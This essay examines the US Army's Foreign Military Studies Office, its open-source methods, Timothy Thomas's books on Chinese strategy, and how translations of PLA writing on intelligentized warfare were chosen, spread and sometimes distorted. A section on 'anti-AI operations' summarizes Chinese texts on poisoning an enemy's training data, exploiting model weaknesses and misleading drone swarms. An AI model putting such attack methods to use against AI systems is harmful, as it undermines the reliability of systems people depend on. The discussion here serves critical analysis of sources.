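# The Foreign Military Studies Office and its analysis of Chinese intelligentized warfare

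## What the Foreign Military Studies Office is and how it reads foreign military writing

The Foreign Military Studies Office is a small US Army research office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Its analysts read what foreign armed forces, governments and news outlets publish openly, translate parts of it, and write commentary for American soldiers, intelligence staffs and military schools. It began in 1986 as the Soviet Army Studies Office and expanded its coverage to the rest of the world after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its periodical is *OE Watch*, where "OE" stands for operational environment, the Army's term for the conditions that shape a commander's decisions and the use of forces.

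The office studies China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), among other subjects, and two PLA terms recur in that work. Informatized warfare is war decided by networks, sensors and control of information. Intelligentized warfare is the stage the PLA expects next, in which AI and autonomous systems shape command, weapons and the contest to influence human judgment. Few American officers read Chinese, so what they learn about either idea depends heavily on who chose and translated the texts, and on whether the original writers had any standing to speak for the PLA.

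### History and staff

General William Richardson, head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), modeled the office on the Soviet Studies Research Centre at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, which was already studying the Soviet military from open sources for the British Army. Peter Vigor founded the centre, and Christopher Donnelly later ran it. Jacob Kipp, a historian who joined the office in 1986 and became its director in 2003, described its founding in the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* (2005). He wrote that Richardson chose Fort Leavenworth because the Combined Arms Center there had a critical part in developing Army doctrine.

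Turbiville, Prinslow and Waller (1999) recalled in *Assessing Emerging Threats Through Open Sources* that when Army and Pentagon staffs first discussed the idea in 1985, some of them resisted it because they believed open Soviet military writing was nothing but disinformation. Graham Turbiville was the office's director when the paper was published.

Bruce Menning was the first director. David Glantz, an Army colonel, headed research and later succeeded him. They worked with Foreign Area Officers, whom the Army trains in the language and affairs of a region, and with civilian academics who had published on Russian and Soviet military history. The Vietnam Archive's *Soviet Army Studies Office Collection (1610) Finding Aid* (2005) lists some of their work. In 1989 Glantz was writing about Soviet operational art, the level of war between strategy and tactics, and Lester Grau was writing about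 how far into enemy territory Soviet planners set their objectives. By December 1990 Kipp had released a paper titled "Where Then is the Threat?" and Turbiville had turned to the Soviet drug trade.

The office took its present name in 1991. Kipp acknowledged that a small organization devoted to one state does not easily become one that covers the globe. The office added subjects piecemeal: organized crime and terrorism, especially in Latin America; the former communist states; the Balkan wars; and Chechnya. In the late 1990s it also took over running the World Basic Information Library, an online collection that military reservists built from home in exchange for retirement points. By 2005 the library had more than 400,000 entries. A research program on China, centered on Timothy Thomas's books on Chinese information warfare, was then among the newest and fastest-growing parts of the office.

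The office has moved within the Army several times. In 1999 it belonged to the Center for Army Lessons Learned. In 2000 it moved under TRADOC's intelligence staff, now the G-2, which ended its direct tie to the Combined Arms Center, although it stayed on the same post. In 2025 the Army merged TRADOC with Army Futures Command to form the Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM. INDSR, a defense research institute in Taiwan, dates the new command to September. Issue 7 of the office's *OE Watch* (2025), from 16 September, still carried TRADOC's name. Issue 8 of its *Operational Environment Watch* (2025), from 17 December, listed the office under the T2COM G-2.

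Open-source research at Fort Leavenworth continued into 2026. The University of Kansas' *KU Security Affairs Research Fellowship* pays students to write three-to-five-page papers for the T2COM G-2 there, with an application deadline of 17 August 2026. The announcement mentions the G-2 but not the office, so it doesn't show how the G-2 now divides the work.

The office's staff is small for its worldwide remit. Issue 9 of the Foreign Military Studies Office's *OE Watch* (2025) has fifteen items and credits ten analysts and contributors. The editor-in-chief, Jason Warner, specializes in Africa and terrorism. The Hudson Institute's *Jason Warner* lists him as the office's director of research. Of the four items under the heading "China", one is about Taiwan's undersea cables, one is about Mexican tariffs, and two, both by Cindy Hurst, are about the PLA.

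### The open-source method

In Kipp's time, TRADOC's intelligence staff approved a research plan for the Foreign Military Studies Office each year and gave it eleven points of guidance. Among other things, the office was to "look away from the herd and over the horizon", study middle- and long-term trends, and avoid advising on how US forces should organize. It still describes its field as the "understudied and unconsidered", and its product as insight into what foreigners "think they think". In the Soviet years, the office took tasks from the Army's chief of staff and two senior commanders. By common agreement, it counted the Soviets as a fourth source of tasks, because new topics kept appearing in their journals.

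The analyst then looks for texts in the original language. Many early doubters came to accept that such texts could be credible, because even an institution that wants to keep secrets or deceive outsiders has to communicate with its own members. Turbiville and colleagues added that in Soviet material, even a slight change in phrasing or in where an article appeared had meaning. Someone who knows Russian but not the Soviet army would miss that meaning.

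That argument is good for staff journals and textbooks, which officers write for other officers. It is much weaker for a news website with a general audience, where the writer isn't instructing anyone and may know no more than the readers.

Analysts next translate the material, comment on it and weigh each account against others. Turbiville and colleagues borrowed an illustration from Alan Tompkins, who taught open-source methods. In it, a journalist, a foreign academic, a local official, a tenth-grader from Wichita and members of the Flat Earth Society all report the same event, and a skilled analyst can form a balanced picture from their accounts. They add in a footnote that analysts must stay alert to deception.

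The office publishes only unclassified work. Kipp cited an estimate by Sherman Kent, an early theorist of American intelligence, that a state can learn about 90 percent of what it needs to know about other states by open means. Kipp called the office's output "a lesser but important sort of knowledge" than intelligence that also draws on secret sources. Richardson had wanted the office's work to be public so that others could argue with it. Because the work is unclassified, an analyst who has seen secret evidence for or against a foreign author's claim cannot include that evidence.

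### One item from *OE Watch*

Hurst's "Chinese Victory Day Parade Highlights Critical Strategic Shift", in Issue 9 of 2025, fills two pages. The first page has her commentary, a photograph of the Beijing parade of 3 September 2025, and a sentence from the Chinese text in large type. The second has the source line, several paragraphs of the text in English with ellipses where she cut it, and a note on a Chinese idiom. A disclaimer near the front of the issue states that the views in every item are the author's and do not represent the policy of the Army, the Department of Defense or the government.

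The Chinese writer discusses the Information Support Force, the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, which paraded together for the first time. All three came out of the Strategic Support Force. The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, created that force in 2015 and dissolved it in April 2024. According to the writer, it was meant to fix a problem known as "nine dragons governing the water", an idiom for having too many managers and no clear lines of authority. But putting space, cyber and electronic warfare in one force spread resources thin and left laymen commanding experts. The writer concedes that the PLA, unlike the US military, has not tested its abilities in war.

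The source line gives the piece's Chinese title, an English version of the title, the date 9 September 2025 and a web address. It lists the publisher as "Tencent (China's largest multinational technology conglomerate)", which describes the company that owns the website. It does not name the author or indicate whether that person had any connection to the PLA. Hurst does call it an opinion piece in her first paragraph.

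Her commentary mostly attributes the writer's claims to the writer, with phrases such as "the article explains", but not always. In the translated excerpt, "practice has shown" that the single force worked badly. She writes that the Central Military Commission "found" this, which turns an anonymous writer's judgment into a finding by China's highest military body. She also writes that China is seeking to weave AI into a new combat network. The excerpt omits the passage containing that point, and its closest remark is about algorithms becoming "the new ammunition". The item's headline and the summary at the front of the issue both present the strategic shift as fact.

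Beijing officially announced the 2024 reorganization, and the parade was public. But the explanation of why the Strategic Support Force failed rests on the Tencent writer alone. One small sign that the writer departed from official usage is the Chinese title, which calls the three forces *junzhong*, or services, the word for the army and navy. The defense ministry's April 2024 announcement classed them as *bingzhong*, or arms, a lower category.

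Readers can catch mistakes in the commentary by checking it against the excerpt printed beside it. Hurst's other item in the issue describes a brigade whose "Red Army" and "Blue Army" swap roles in training. According to a note to the item, Red usually stands for the enemy and Blue for the Chinese side, which is the reverse of PLA practice. The excerpt on the same page points to the error, since it calls the Blue Army the "grinding stone" on which the troops sharpen their skills.

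The number of sources varies by item. Matthew Stein's piece on Turkey and Syria, also in Issue 9, uses a Turkish newspaper, a Saudi-owned magazine and a Lebanese website. Hurst's piece on the parade uses only the Tencent article.

### How Chinese sources differ in authority

An authoritative source states the position of a military or party leadership. The most authoritative Chinese sources are speeches by Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, and reports to party congresses. The government's defense white papers rank just below them. These texts are authoritative but brief and general. The 2019 white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, which is good evidence that the leadership accepts the idea but almost no evidence about the weapons or units it has in mind. The PLA's operational regulations would supply that detail, but the PLA does not publish them.

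Textbooks from the PLA's academies rank next. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy*, which the Academy of Military Science issued in 2013 and the National Defense University in 2020. Teams of officers write these textbooks to teach other officers, so they are strong evidence of what the PLA's schools consider sound, though they can be behind or ahead of actual practice.

*PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, needs more care because it prints several kinds of text. Its editorials state the leadership's position. A signed essay by a researcher or serving officer has passed the editors, so it falls within the range of permitted opinion, but the argument is still the author's, and the paper can publish essays that disagree with each other. Commercial websites such as Tencent and Sina rank last, but they also reprint articles from the military press, so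 an analyst has to trace a text to its first publication before ranking it.

Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, argues that authoritative Chinese military texts are becoming scarce and that the existing ones have not kept up with the PLA's reorganizations. He finds recent journal and newspaper articles a poor substitute because they are either vague about how the PLA would use new technology in war or full of political jargon. Without authoritative sources, he judges, analysts largely do not know how AI and autonomous systems fit into Chinese campaign planning. They rely on inference instead, and the less able ones assume that the PLA thinks as they do.

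American capacity to translate the texts that do exist is also shrinking. The Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute translated both editions of the *Science of Military Strategy* into English, along with other PLA textbooks. Mattis and Nye (2026), in *China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?*, report that Air University, the institute's parent, has decided to close it. The Air Force says military personnel are continuing the mission, but the institute's director says its ten civilians always did the research. *OE Watch* can't replace the institute's translations because it prints only short excerpts, many from the press. Mattis and Nye, who both work with a private research foundation, doubt that outside organizations could translate doctrine on the same scale.

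### From a translated text to an adopted idea

Even a faithful translation of a well-placed author shows only that the author proposed an idea. Before the idea changes how the PLA fights, the leadership has to adopt it, staffs have to write it into regulations, and someone has to pay for equipment and train units to use it. Some ideas fail at each stage. Hurst allows for this in her item on the brigade, noting that the role-swapping is still in its testing phase and describing what it could do "if widely adopted".

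The office's analysts are instructed to look where others do not, so they will pick an unusual article over the tenth restatement of a familiar line. This helps readers who want early warning, but it makes the number of striking ideas in *OE Watch* a bad measure of how common those ideas are in the PLA. Several translations on one theme may reflect an analyst's interest as much as a Chinese trend.

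Evidence of adoption has to come from other sources, such as procurement notices, reports of exercises, new units and weapons tests. China has moved to restrict much of this evidence. According to Morris, rules that its internet regulator released in February 2025 forbid people to publish undisclosed details of weapons development and testing, of drills and deployments, and of the organization and combat capabilities of PLA units.

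## Timothy Thomas's books on Chinese information warfare

Timothy Thomas specialized in the Soviet Union before he began writing about China. He graduated from West Point, commanded a company in the 82nd Airborne Division, and as a Foreign Area Officer directed Soviet studies at the Army's Russian Institute in Garmisch, Germany. Later, as a senior analyst at the Foreign Military Studies Office, he wrote five books on Chinese information warfare and strategy while also working on Russia.

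The first three books follow the Chinese literature chronologically. *Dragon Bytes* (2004) covers 1999 to 2003, when PLA authors were defining information-warfare stratagems as clever ways to win information supremacy at small cost. *Decoding the Virtual Dragon* (2007) covers 2003 to 2006 and includes Thomas's diagram of how the PLA's *Science of Military Strategy* presents strategy. *The Dragon's Quantum Leap* (2009) mostly covers 2006 to 2008 and also summarizes several Chinese articles on military culture. In the last two books, from 2012 and 2014, Thomas tried to explain the thinking behind this material.

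Thomas (2014) states in *China's Military Strategy* that he does not speak Chinese. He thanks the translators whom the office hired on contract, takes sole responsibility for choosing and analyzing the texts, and adds that some American specialists on the PLA may "disagree profoundly" with him. He also depended on the translators to point out the kind of small changes in phrasing that Turbiville and colleagues valued in Soviet texts.

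### Three tracks of cyber activity

*Three Faces of the Cyber Dragon* (Thomas, 2012) sorts China's cyber activity into three tracks. In the first, China presents itself as peaceful. It published an internet white paper in 2010, proposed a code of conduct for information security at the United Nations in 2011, and expanded its state media abroad. The second is espionage, including the intrusion at Google known as Operation Aurora and the theft of terabytes of data from other organizations. The third is preparation for attack, for which Thomas cites PLA writing on preemptive cyber operations and a "Blue Force" that imitates American cyber units in exercises.

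The evidence for espionage is the strongest, because victims and investigators found the intrusions in their own networks. James Lewis, a security specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that American agencies had traced the groups through computer forensics and intelligence collection. For the third track, Thomas relies mainly on theory and training, which show that the PLA was thinking about attack but do not show what it could do.

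Thomas connects the two through reconnaissance. An intruder who maps a network in peacetime, or leaves hostile code in it, can use that access when a war begins. He calls the result a cyber form of *shi*, or strategic advantage, and links it to the Chinese idea of "victory before the first battle".

Later events fit this warning. In February 2024, US security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications operators, and judged that the hackers were preparing for disruptive attacks in a crisis. This doesn't show that the hackers had *shi* in mind, since any military planner can see the use of access to an enemy's power grid.

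### Sun Tzu, Marx and Mao

The 2014 book is about how PLA strategists reason. Thomas traces their habits of thought to Sun Tzu, whom tradition credits with the ancient *Art of War*, Karl Marx, and Mao Zedong. Marx is the least expected of the three. Thomas opens with a four-question quiz based on Chinese military texts, and the answer to every question is Marx. One question is who developed People's War, the doctrine of mobilizing a population against a stronger enemy, which most readers would attribute to Mao.

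Thomas takes two terms from Marx, "objective reality" and "subjective initiative". A strategist starts with the facts as they are, such as geography, the state of technology and the location of troops. PLA authors assess some of these facts using "comprehensive national power", an estimate of a country's total strength that includes its economy and science. The strategist then looks for a way to exploit or change those facts through his own inventiveness, often with a stratagem. If he succeeds, he gains *shi*. Mao similarly described war as a contest of ability between commanders who must work with the forces and money they have. Much of the thinking about stratagems and advantage comes from Sun Tzu.

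Thomas has good evidence that the formula is standard. General Fu Quanyou, a member of the Central Military Commission, used it in 1999, and it appears again in the *Science of Military Strategy* of 2001 and in a National Defense University book of 2007. But PLA officers write for a party that expects Marxist language, so they may use the formula partly as a courtesy. Thomas suspects that modern Chinese writers "impose the Marxist template" on Sun Tzu.

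The formula is also general enough to describe American staffs, who assess a situation and then look for ways to exploit it. Thomas concedes that they practice manipulation too, citing the fake Marine landing in the 1991 Gulf War. Showing that Marx matters would require an example of a decision that Chinese planners made differently because of him. Thomas's case studies cover cyber espionage and China's pursuit of resources, but in them he applies the formula to things China had already done, and nearly any policy would fit it.

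### *Shi*, stratagems and attacks on systems

*Shi* has no settled English translation. Thomas lists "energy", "momentum", "configuration", "posture of the army" and "strategic advantage", all of which recognized translators have used for the same chapter title in *The Art of War*. He prefers Roger Ames's version, "strategic advantage". The choice matters because an advantage is something a person sets out to get. François Jullien, whom Thomas also cites, defines *shi* as potential that comes from the disposition of things rather than from human initiative. A reader who starts from Jullien's definition has less reason to see a plan behind every favorable position China holds.

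Thomas's account of stratagems draws on *Campaign Stratagems*, a 2002 book from the PLA's National Defense University that describes how to mislead an enemy commander. The planner studies the commander's beliefs, personality and staff procedures. He then sends information attractive enough to shape the commander's judgment, follows it with material that seems to confirm it, and blocks whatever would reveal the deception. He uses several channels in case one fails, and watches for feedback in case the enemy has recognized the deception and is using it against him. The aim is to influence what the book calls the enemy's "intelligence-judgment-decision" process.

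Other PLA authors wanted to combine this tradition with modern technology, and some were critical of the tradition itself. Li Bingyan, a PLA strategist, complained in 2002 that China's attachment to trickery and neglect of science had held it back, and he urged the PLA to borrow from Western military science. In 2010 Xue Guoan of the National Defense University faulted traditional Chinese strategy for relying on the classics and neglecting weapons and sea power. Thomas reports both men's criticisms, but they fit poorly with his account of an unbroken line of thought from Sun Tzu, since Li and Xue saw the tradition as partly a problem to overcome.

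Thomas also describes attacks on systems. Modern forces depend on links between sensors, command posts and weapons, so an attacker who destroys a few critical nodes may paralyze the whole force without destroying most of its parts. PLA authors call this system sabotage, and some compare it to acupuncture. It complements the stratagem, because a commander decides badly whether his sensors fail or give him false information. Authoritative sources support this idea more firmly than Thomas's other central ideas. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* discusses sabotage against systems, and the government's 2015 white paper calls for "system-vs-system operations".

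### Counting titles

By 2020 Thomas was working at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. *The Chinese Way of War* (Thomas, 2020) compares PLA thought under Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping and extends his method to AI. The Army's Futures and Concepts Center, which studied how the Army should fight in the future, sponsored the report. The sponsorship shows that the Army wanted the analysis, but not that it changed any plan because of it. Thomas cites a number of *OE Watch* items in the report, so some of the office's work also reached the sponsor.

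Thomas reviewed more than 400 article titles in *China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, mostly from its English tables of contents. For 1999 to 2003, he found 21 articles on high-tech war, three on active defense (a defensive strategy that allows offensive operations) and one on People's War. He inferred that the PLA's focus had shifted from traditional themes to winning a contemporary war.

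| Subject, 1999–2003 | Titles | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| High-tech war | 21 | 6 in issue 1 of 1999 |
| Active defense | 3 | None |
| People's War | 1 | None |
| Mao Zedong | 30 | 15 in issue 6 of 2003 |
| Marx | 25 | Not listed by issue |
| Sun Tzu | 19 | 6 or more in issue 2 of 1999 |

High-tech war accounts for 21 of the 25 titles in Thomas's comparison, or 84 percent. If Mao is counted as a traditional theme, traditional titles outnumber high-tech ones. Elsewhere in the report, Thomas uses the many articles on Sun Tzu, Marx and Mao as evidence of continuity. The same journal can thus support a claim of change or continuity, depending on which subjects he compares. Showing a switch would also require earlier issues of the journal, and Thomas had none from before 1999.

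Editors' plans also distort the totals. The final issue of 2003 marked the 110th anniversary of Mao's birth, which explains half the titles about him. Without that issue and the first issue of 1999, Mao and high-tech war have fifteen titles each. The 1999 issue does contain good evidence of priorities, but it comes from one author, Fu Quanyou, who wrote about winning high-tech local wars. Because Fu was a member of the Central Military Commission, his essay is better evidence of the leadership's concerns than five essays by lesser-known officers.

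Titles can also omit what an article argues. In 2002 Chen Zhou published a comparison of Chinese "modern local war" with American limited war. His title mentions neither People's War nor active defense, so neither count includes the article. But according to Thomas's summary, Chen based modern local war on People's War and described its defense as active. Thomas also doesn't give the total number of articles the journal printed, so a reader can't calculate each subject's share.

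The method works better for comparing periods. Titles with "high-tech" fell from about four a year under Jiang to a total of three in the nine years from 2004 to 2012, while "information" and a few related terms appeared 102 times. One special issue could not produce a change that large. The change is solid evidence that the PLA's official vocabulary had moved to informatized warfare, but not that its units had learned to fight that way.

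### From stratagems to algorithms

The counts show little sign of the coming turn to AI. For 2013 to 2018, Thomas lists two titles on AI and one on algorithm war, compared with 32 on civil-military integration, the policy of sharing technology and resources between the civilian economy and the PLA. He had no tables of contents for 2019 and 2020, so for AI he used articles from March 2018 to March 2020, most of them signed opinion essays in *PLA Daily*.

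Thomas's older themes recur in these Chinese writings on AI warfare. In October 2018, Lu Zhisheng expected four forms of AI operation: swarms, hidden systems that lie dormant until needed, weapons that act without human command, and strikes that disable an enemy's key nodes. In January 2019, Li Minghai called algorithms "stratagem mechanisms" and predicted that war would become a contest between algorithms. If a commander relies on software to judge the battlefield, an enemy can mislead him by making the software produce false results.

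Several of the writers saw this as a danger to China as well. Gu Jingchao and Liu Kui warned in March 2019 that an opponent who worked out the logic of an AI system could lead it into false judgments. Yuan Yi and two coauthors thought most tactical command authority was passing to AI, but insisted that humans must keep strategic command.

In his summary, Thomas writes that AI "is now being used to help design warfare" and repeats the phrase for emphasis, but the essays he cites are mostly about what AI will do or ought to do. The closest match, a February 2019 piece on naval operations, says that planners should calculate a campaign in advance and that AI-driven concepts should be tested, recommendations that Thomas presents as current practice.

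### Deception and the 2019 white paper

China's government said in its July 2019 defense white paper that the PLA had not yet completed mechanization, the re-equipping of its forces with modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Thomas calls this "a total fabrication" and an example of the stratagem "appear weak when strong".

He had reasons to be suspicious. Governments write white papers partly for foreign readers, and this one never mentioned civil-military integration, although the PLA's leading journal had discussed it extensively. *Campaign Stratagems* also advises planners to cultivate channels in peacetime that the enemy will come to trust, then use them to pass false information in war. An official document that foreign analysts treat as authoritative would suit that purpose very well.

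But the evidence Thomas sets against the white paper is mostly about research and theories of war rather than the PLA's equipment. He cites essays on AI, Chinese work on quantum communications, and a 2015 article by Wen Bing, who wrote that informatized war had moved beyond "mechanization plus informatization". An army can run an advanced quantum program while some of its brigades still drive old tanks. The white paper also set 2020 as the date for generally achieving mechanization, so if this was a ruse, it could not have lasted long.

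Thomas's reasoning also has a logical problem. He treats Chinese admissions of weakness as signs of strength, but a weak army may admit that it is weak, and a strong army that wants to deceive will say the same. If both are about equally likely to say it, the admission is almost no evidence either way, and an analyst should leave his estimate unchanged. Since Thomas also treats Chinese claims of progress as signs of strength, his estimate can only go up.

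Other evidence could count against the idea of a ruse. Equipment inventories and spending on basic vehicles and training would bear directly on mechanization. Complaints that officers address to one another would also be useful evidence, because an army that deceives its own members about its faults cannot fix them. Thomas cites one such complaint in a footnote, a December 2019 *PLA Daily* article in which Yan Xiaofeng wrote that the PLA lacked flexibility because it neither encouraged innovation nor tolerated failure. The article shows that PLA writers admitted weakness at home too, though it does not prove that the white paper was honest about mechanization.

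Thomas had opened the 2012 book with a similar admission from Fang Binxing, the designer of China's internet censorship system, who said that Chinese research always trailed that of more advanced countries and that the weaker side needed different tactics. Thomas took this as a sincere explanation of China's behavior. He gives no rule for distinguishing Fang's modesty from the white paper's.

Without such a rule, the search for stratagems has no natural stopping point. At the end of the 2014 book, Thomas lists questions for analysts to ask about China's new air defense identification zone in the East China Sea, where it required foreign aircraft to identify themselves. One is "What stratagem is at play here?", which assumes that there is one. By 2020 he was applying the idea to the coronavirus, citing a newspaper column for the speculation that Xi had let flights leave Wuhan so that other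 countries would suffer too.

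## How the office translated and interpreted Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare

In late 2019, while Thomas was gathering Chinese essays on AI for his last report, the office translated excerpts from one that had run in *PLA Daily* and in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. Within about a year, writers in the United States, India and Australia had quoted or linked to the translation, some without mentioning the office.

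### What the essay predicted

Michael Peck quoted the translation at length in *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare*, published in the National Interest. The Chinese author expected intelligent machines to enter combat in large numbers and as complete units, so that "human fighters will fade away from the first line of fighting". Machines would fight people or other machines. Exoskeletons, wearable devices, implants and direct brain-computer links would turn the remaining soldiers into "superman combatants".

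The author also counted the cognitive domain as a battlefield, alongside land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum and cyberspace. In PLA writing, this domain is human perception, judgment and will. An army fights there by changing what its enemies believe or how well they decide. The author predicted that "intelligence control" would replace control of space as the center of gravity in war. "Intelligence" here probably means the ability of people or machines to think and decide, rather than the information that spies collect.

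A country can start influencing an enemy's judgment without declaring war, and the author expected the line between peacetime and wartime to blur as military and non-military action merged.

The passages Peck quoted are all predictions, and none mentions a date, a weapons program or a unit. Reprinting the essay in *Qiushi* gave it more readers but did not make it policy.

### How the translation spread

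TRADOC's *Mad Scientist* blog, which discusses future war, published the material as post 199, "'Intelligentization' and a Chinese Vision of Future War". Peck's article reached a more general audience. He credited the office with the translation but did not name the author and identified the publications only as "multiple Chinese government journals", so his readers couldn't judge the author's standing.

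Peck described the vision as "terrifying" and "Terminator-esque". The headline called humans obsolete, though Peck softened this to "almost obsolete" in his first sentence. Neither claim fits an author who wanted to make soldiers stronger and smarter. Peck also defined the cognitive domain as "intellectual skills and knowledge", which leaves out that an enemy can attack it.

A later paper presented one of Peck's own sentences as Chinese thinking. Peck had written that "true power" would rest with nations whose AI could analyze immense amounts of data and make its own decisions at great speed. The wording was his, though he may have been paraphrasing a part of the essay he didn't quote. *Chinese Cognitive Domain Warfare*, published in February 2020 by the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies (CENJOWS), an Indian military think tank, copied much of his article. It introduced this sentence with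 "According to Chinese thinking" and the next translated quotation with "The article elaborates", as if the Chinese author had written both.

The Indian paper from CENJOWS did not mention the office, and a reader could trace the translation only through a link to Peck's article at the end. But it gave a more balanced account of the PLA than Peck had, and it left out the Terminator reference. Peck had quoted Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, about Chinese thinkers who expected war to become too fast for human minds. CENJOWS instead quoted her June 2019 testimony to a congressional commission that the PLA still faced "critical challenges" in finding talent, managing data and adapting as an organization.

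Lyons Jones and Davis (2020) linked to the *Mad Scientist* post in *China military watch*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute column, also without naming the office. The claim had grown firmer as it was repeated. The Chinese author wrote that the cognitive domain "will become" a battle domain. CENJOWS wrote in its opening line that China "introduces" it as one, and Lyons Jones and Davis wrote that China "is adding" it. They also suggested that an opponent might defeat the PLA by preventing it from fighting an intelligentized war. They had other evidence, including a RAND study of PLA operational concepts, but no new evidence about the cognitive domain explains the change from future to present tense.

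### How much influence the office had

Intelligentized warfare had reached American readers well before the translation. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) used Chinese-language documents to describe Chinese thinking on military AI. China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield* covered PLA concepts for "intelligent operations" in February 2019. That October NIDS, Japan's defense research institute, examined the remark about intelligent warfare in China's new white paper. The Pentagon used "intelligentized" in its annual China report of September 2020, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *China Moving Toward New ‘Intelligentized’ Approach to Warfare Says Pentagon*. By then the Pentagon could have found the term in any of these works or in the Chinese originals.

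The Army's interest is easier to document. Thomas Greco, who headed the TRADOC intelligence staff that included the office, asked five officers at the Army War College what intelligentized warfare would look like in 2035 and what skills leaders would need to win. They studied the question from October 2022 to May 2023. In *Techno Warfare 2035*, Carlson, Arvelo and colleagues (2023) judged it "highly likely", which they defined as 71 to 85 percent, that the Chinese concept would evolve into what they called techno-sentient warfare. Quantum computing and advanced AI would then support space, cyber and influence operations, and some of the fighting would be automated.

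The team based its forecasts on interviews, published sources and the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas separately and then rank them together. It rated its confidence as moderate. The forecast will be hard to check even in 2035, because the team invented the category and set no clear threshold for which wars belong in it.

Greco's question shows that a Chinese concept had become part of the Army's thinking about its own future, but not which text prompted him to ask. The team's footnote defining intelligentized warfare cites the Japanese researcher Koichiro Takagi. In a paper on the Japan Ministry of Defense's website, Takagi argues that Beijing intends to use the concept to take control of Taiwan without a conventional war. Carlson and colleagues similarly describe it as a way to achieve dominance "without waging conventional warfare". They attribute the concept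 to the 2019 white paper, but that document mentions it only in passing, so much of their detail probably comes from Takagi and other interpreters.

### Operations against an enemy's AI

By 2025 the office was also covering Chinese ideas for defeating an army that relies on AI. In Issue 7 of the office's *OE Watch*, Cindy Hurst compared two Chinese texts on "anti-AI operations". One, a *PLA Daily* essay of 20 May 2025, divides AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and treats each as a target.

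Attacks on data feed a model false or altered information while it is learning or making judgments. Attacks on algorithms exploit a model's poor ability to adapt to situations unlike those in its training. Hurst's notes illustrate this limit with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who won a game against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo by finding a weakness in its play. Attackers can target computing power physically, by striking data centers and networks, or indirectly, by flooding the enemy with meaningless data that uses up its capacity.

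The other text is a more vivid article on Tencent's website, published within days of the first. It calls false data "ridiculously" cheap to produce, describes a scenario in which drones fly in the style of a square dance to confuse enemy software, and compares the loss of computing power to a return to dial-up internet. Hurst took the large quotation on the item's first page from this article. The quotation describes a paradox in which smarter systems are also more vulnerable, and her commentary ends on the same idea.

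The item's headline is "China Develops Capabilities for Anti-AI Operations", and the summary at the front of the issue states that the PLA "is researching" such methods. The *PLA Daily* excerpt argues only that research on anti-AI warfare is "needed" and is "a way to seize the future". Its writer may know of work already under way, or may be complaining that there isn't enough of it. Only the Tencent article states that the PLA is doing the research, and its source line doesn't give the writer's name or any military position. Hurst's commentary correctly attributes the claim to Tencent, but the summary does not.

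The Tencent article probably isn't independent evidence either. Its title says the PLA "discloses" three ways to counter AI, but the article has the same three targets and drone swarm example as the *PLA Daily* essay. The simplest explanation is that the article rewrote the essay for a popular audience and presented a call for research as a report of research. If so, the item has only one original source.

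Hurst's commentary also changes the drone example. The *PLA Daily* author discusses reconnaissance swarms whose routes come from reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. The author claims that abnormal movements would make the "reward mechanism" fail. Hurst places these movements in "the reinforcement learning phase of programming", when an enemy would normally have no access to the software. The original is confused too, because a trained system in use usually no longer depends on the reward. Unfamiliar movements could still cause it to make mistakes, but because they were missing from its training.

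The PLA probably does research of this kind, since scientists in many countries openly publish work on corrupted data and misleading inputs. A writer in PLA Daily had already warned on 7 May 2020 that algorithms built on big data were still vulnerable to poisoned data. That writer listed this among the risks of using AI in war, whereas the 2025 author presents it as an opportunity to attack.

### McCauley's account of doctrine

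Kevin McCauley, a retired intelligence officer with 31 years in the federal government, used more authoritative sources in his January 2023 brief for the office, *Army Campaign Doctrine in Transition*. He started from PLA textbooks, mainly a 2013 Academy of Military Science volume on army campaigns, and discussed AI in a few pages of background.

The campaigns in these books mix mechanized and informatized warfare. They reminded McCauley of Deep Battle, the Soviet concept of breaking through the front and striking far into the enemy's rear, with modern communications and precision weapons added. PLA theorists expect intelligent warfare to follow. They foresee a contest between algorithms, in which the side with the better ones understands the battlefield sooner and finds and strikes targets faster. McCauley notes that they acknowledge taking many of these ideas, including drone swarms and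 algorithmic warfare, from the US military.

His account of the human role is very different from the headline "Humans Are Obsolete". He writes that PLA theorists still consider people the decisive factor. People will plan the war and choose the methods, and intelligent weapons will carry out their intentions. This is compatible with the 2019 essay, which removed soldiers from the front line but not from command. In a separate reading of *PLA Daily* articles, NIDS (2022) also found that the writers expected humans and machines to make decisions jointly.

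McCauley doubts that the change will come quickly. Theories can take several decades to enter official doctrine and reach the force, and he cites theater commands and combined-arms battalions as reforms that academics had discussed for that long. The PLA had also spent more than twenty years trying to improve its officers' education. Corruption, obsolete courses and difficulty keeping good professors had hindered that effort, and the PLA was still catching up on information technology.

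McCauley's sources may make the PLA look slower than it is, however, because the main textbook was ten years old when he wrote and could not cover later changes. He is also imprecise about whose views he reports, often writing "the PLA believes" where he has just been describing theorists. At one point he lists cognition under both the tangible and the intangible battlefield, which may be a slip or may reflect how unsettled the vocabulary was.

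### Aspiration or early warning

CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, from October 2021, surveys 52 Chinese articles published between 2017 and 2020 and finds an ongoing debate, with more disagreement than a single translated essay can show. Many of the writers expected AI to speed up the whole cycle from collecting intelligence to making a decision. Some thought it would favor whoever strikes first, and some thought cheap robots would make war more likely by reducing casualties and expense.

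The May 2020 essay in PLA Daily is on the worried side of this debate. Its author compared military AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which no major power dares to fall behind and so each adopts systems it can't fully trust. He or she warned that several AI systems on one battlefield could interfere with each other and cause accidents. As machines shortened the time for decisions, human supervision would weaken and the temptation to attack first would grow. Americans who read a translation of this essay instead of the one about "superman combatants" would have formed a very different impression of the newspaper.

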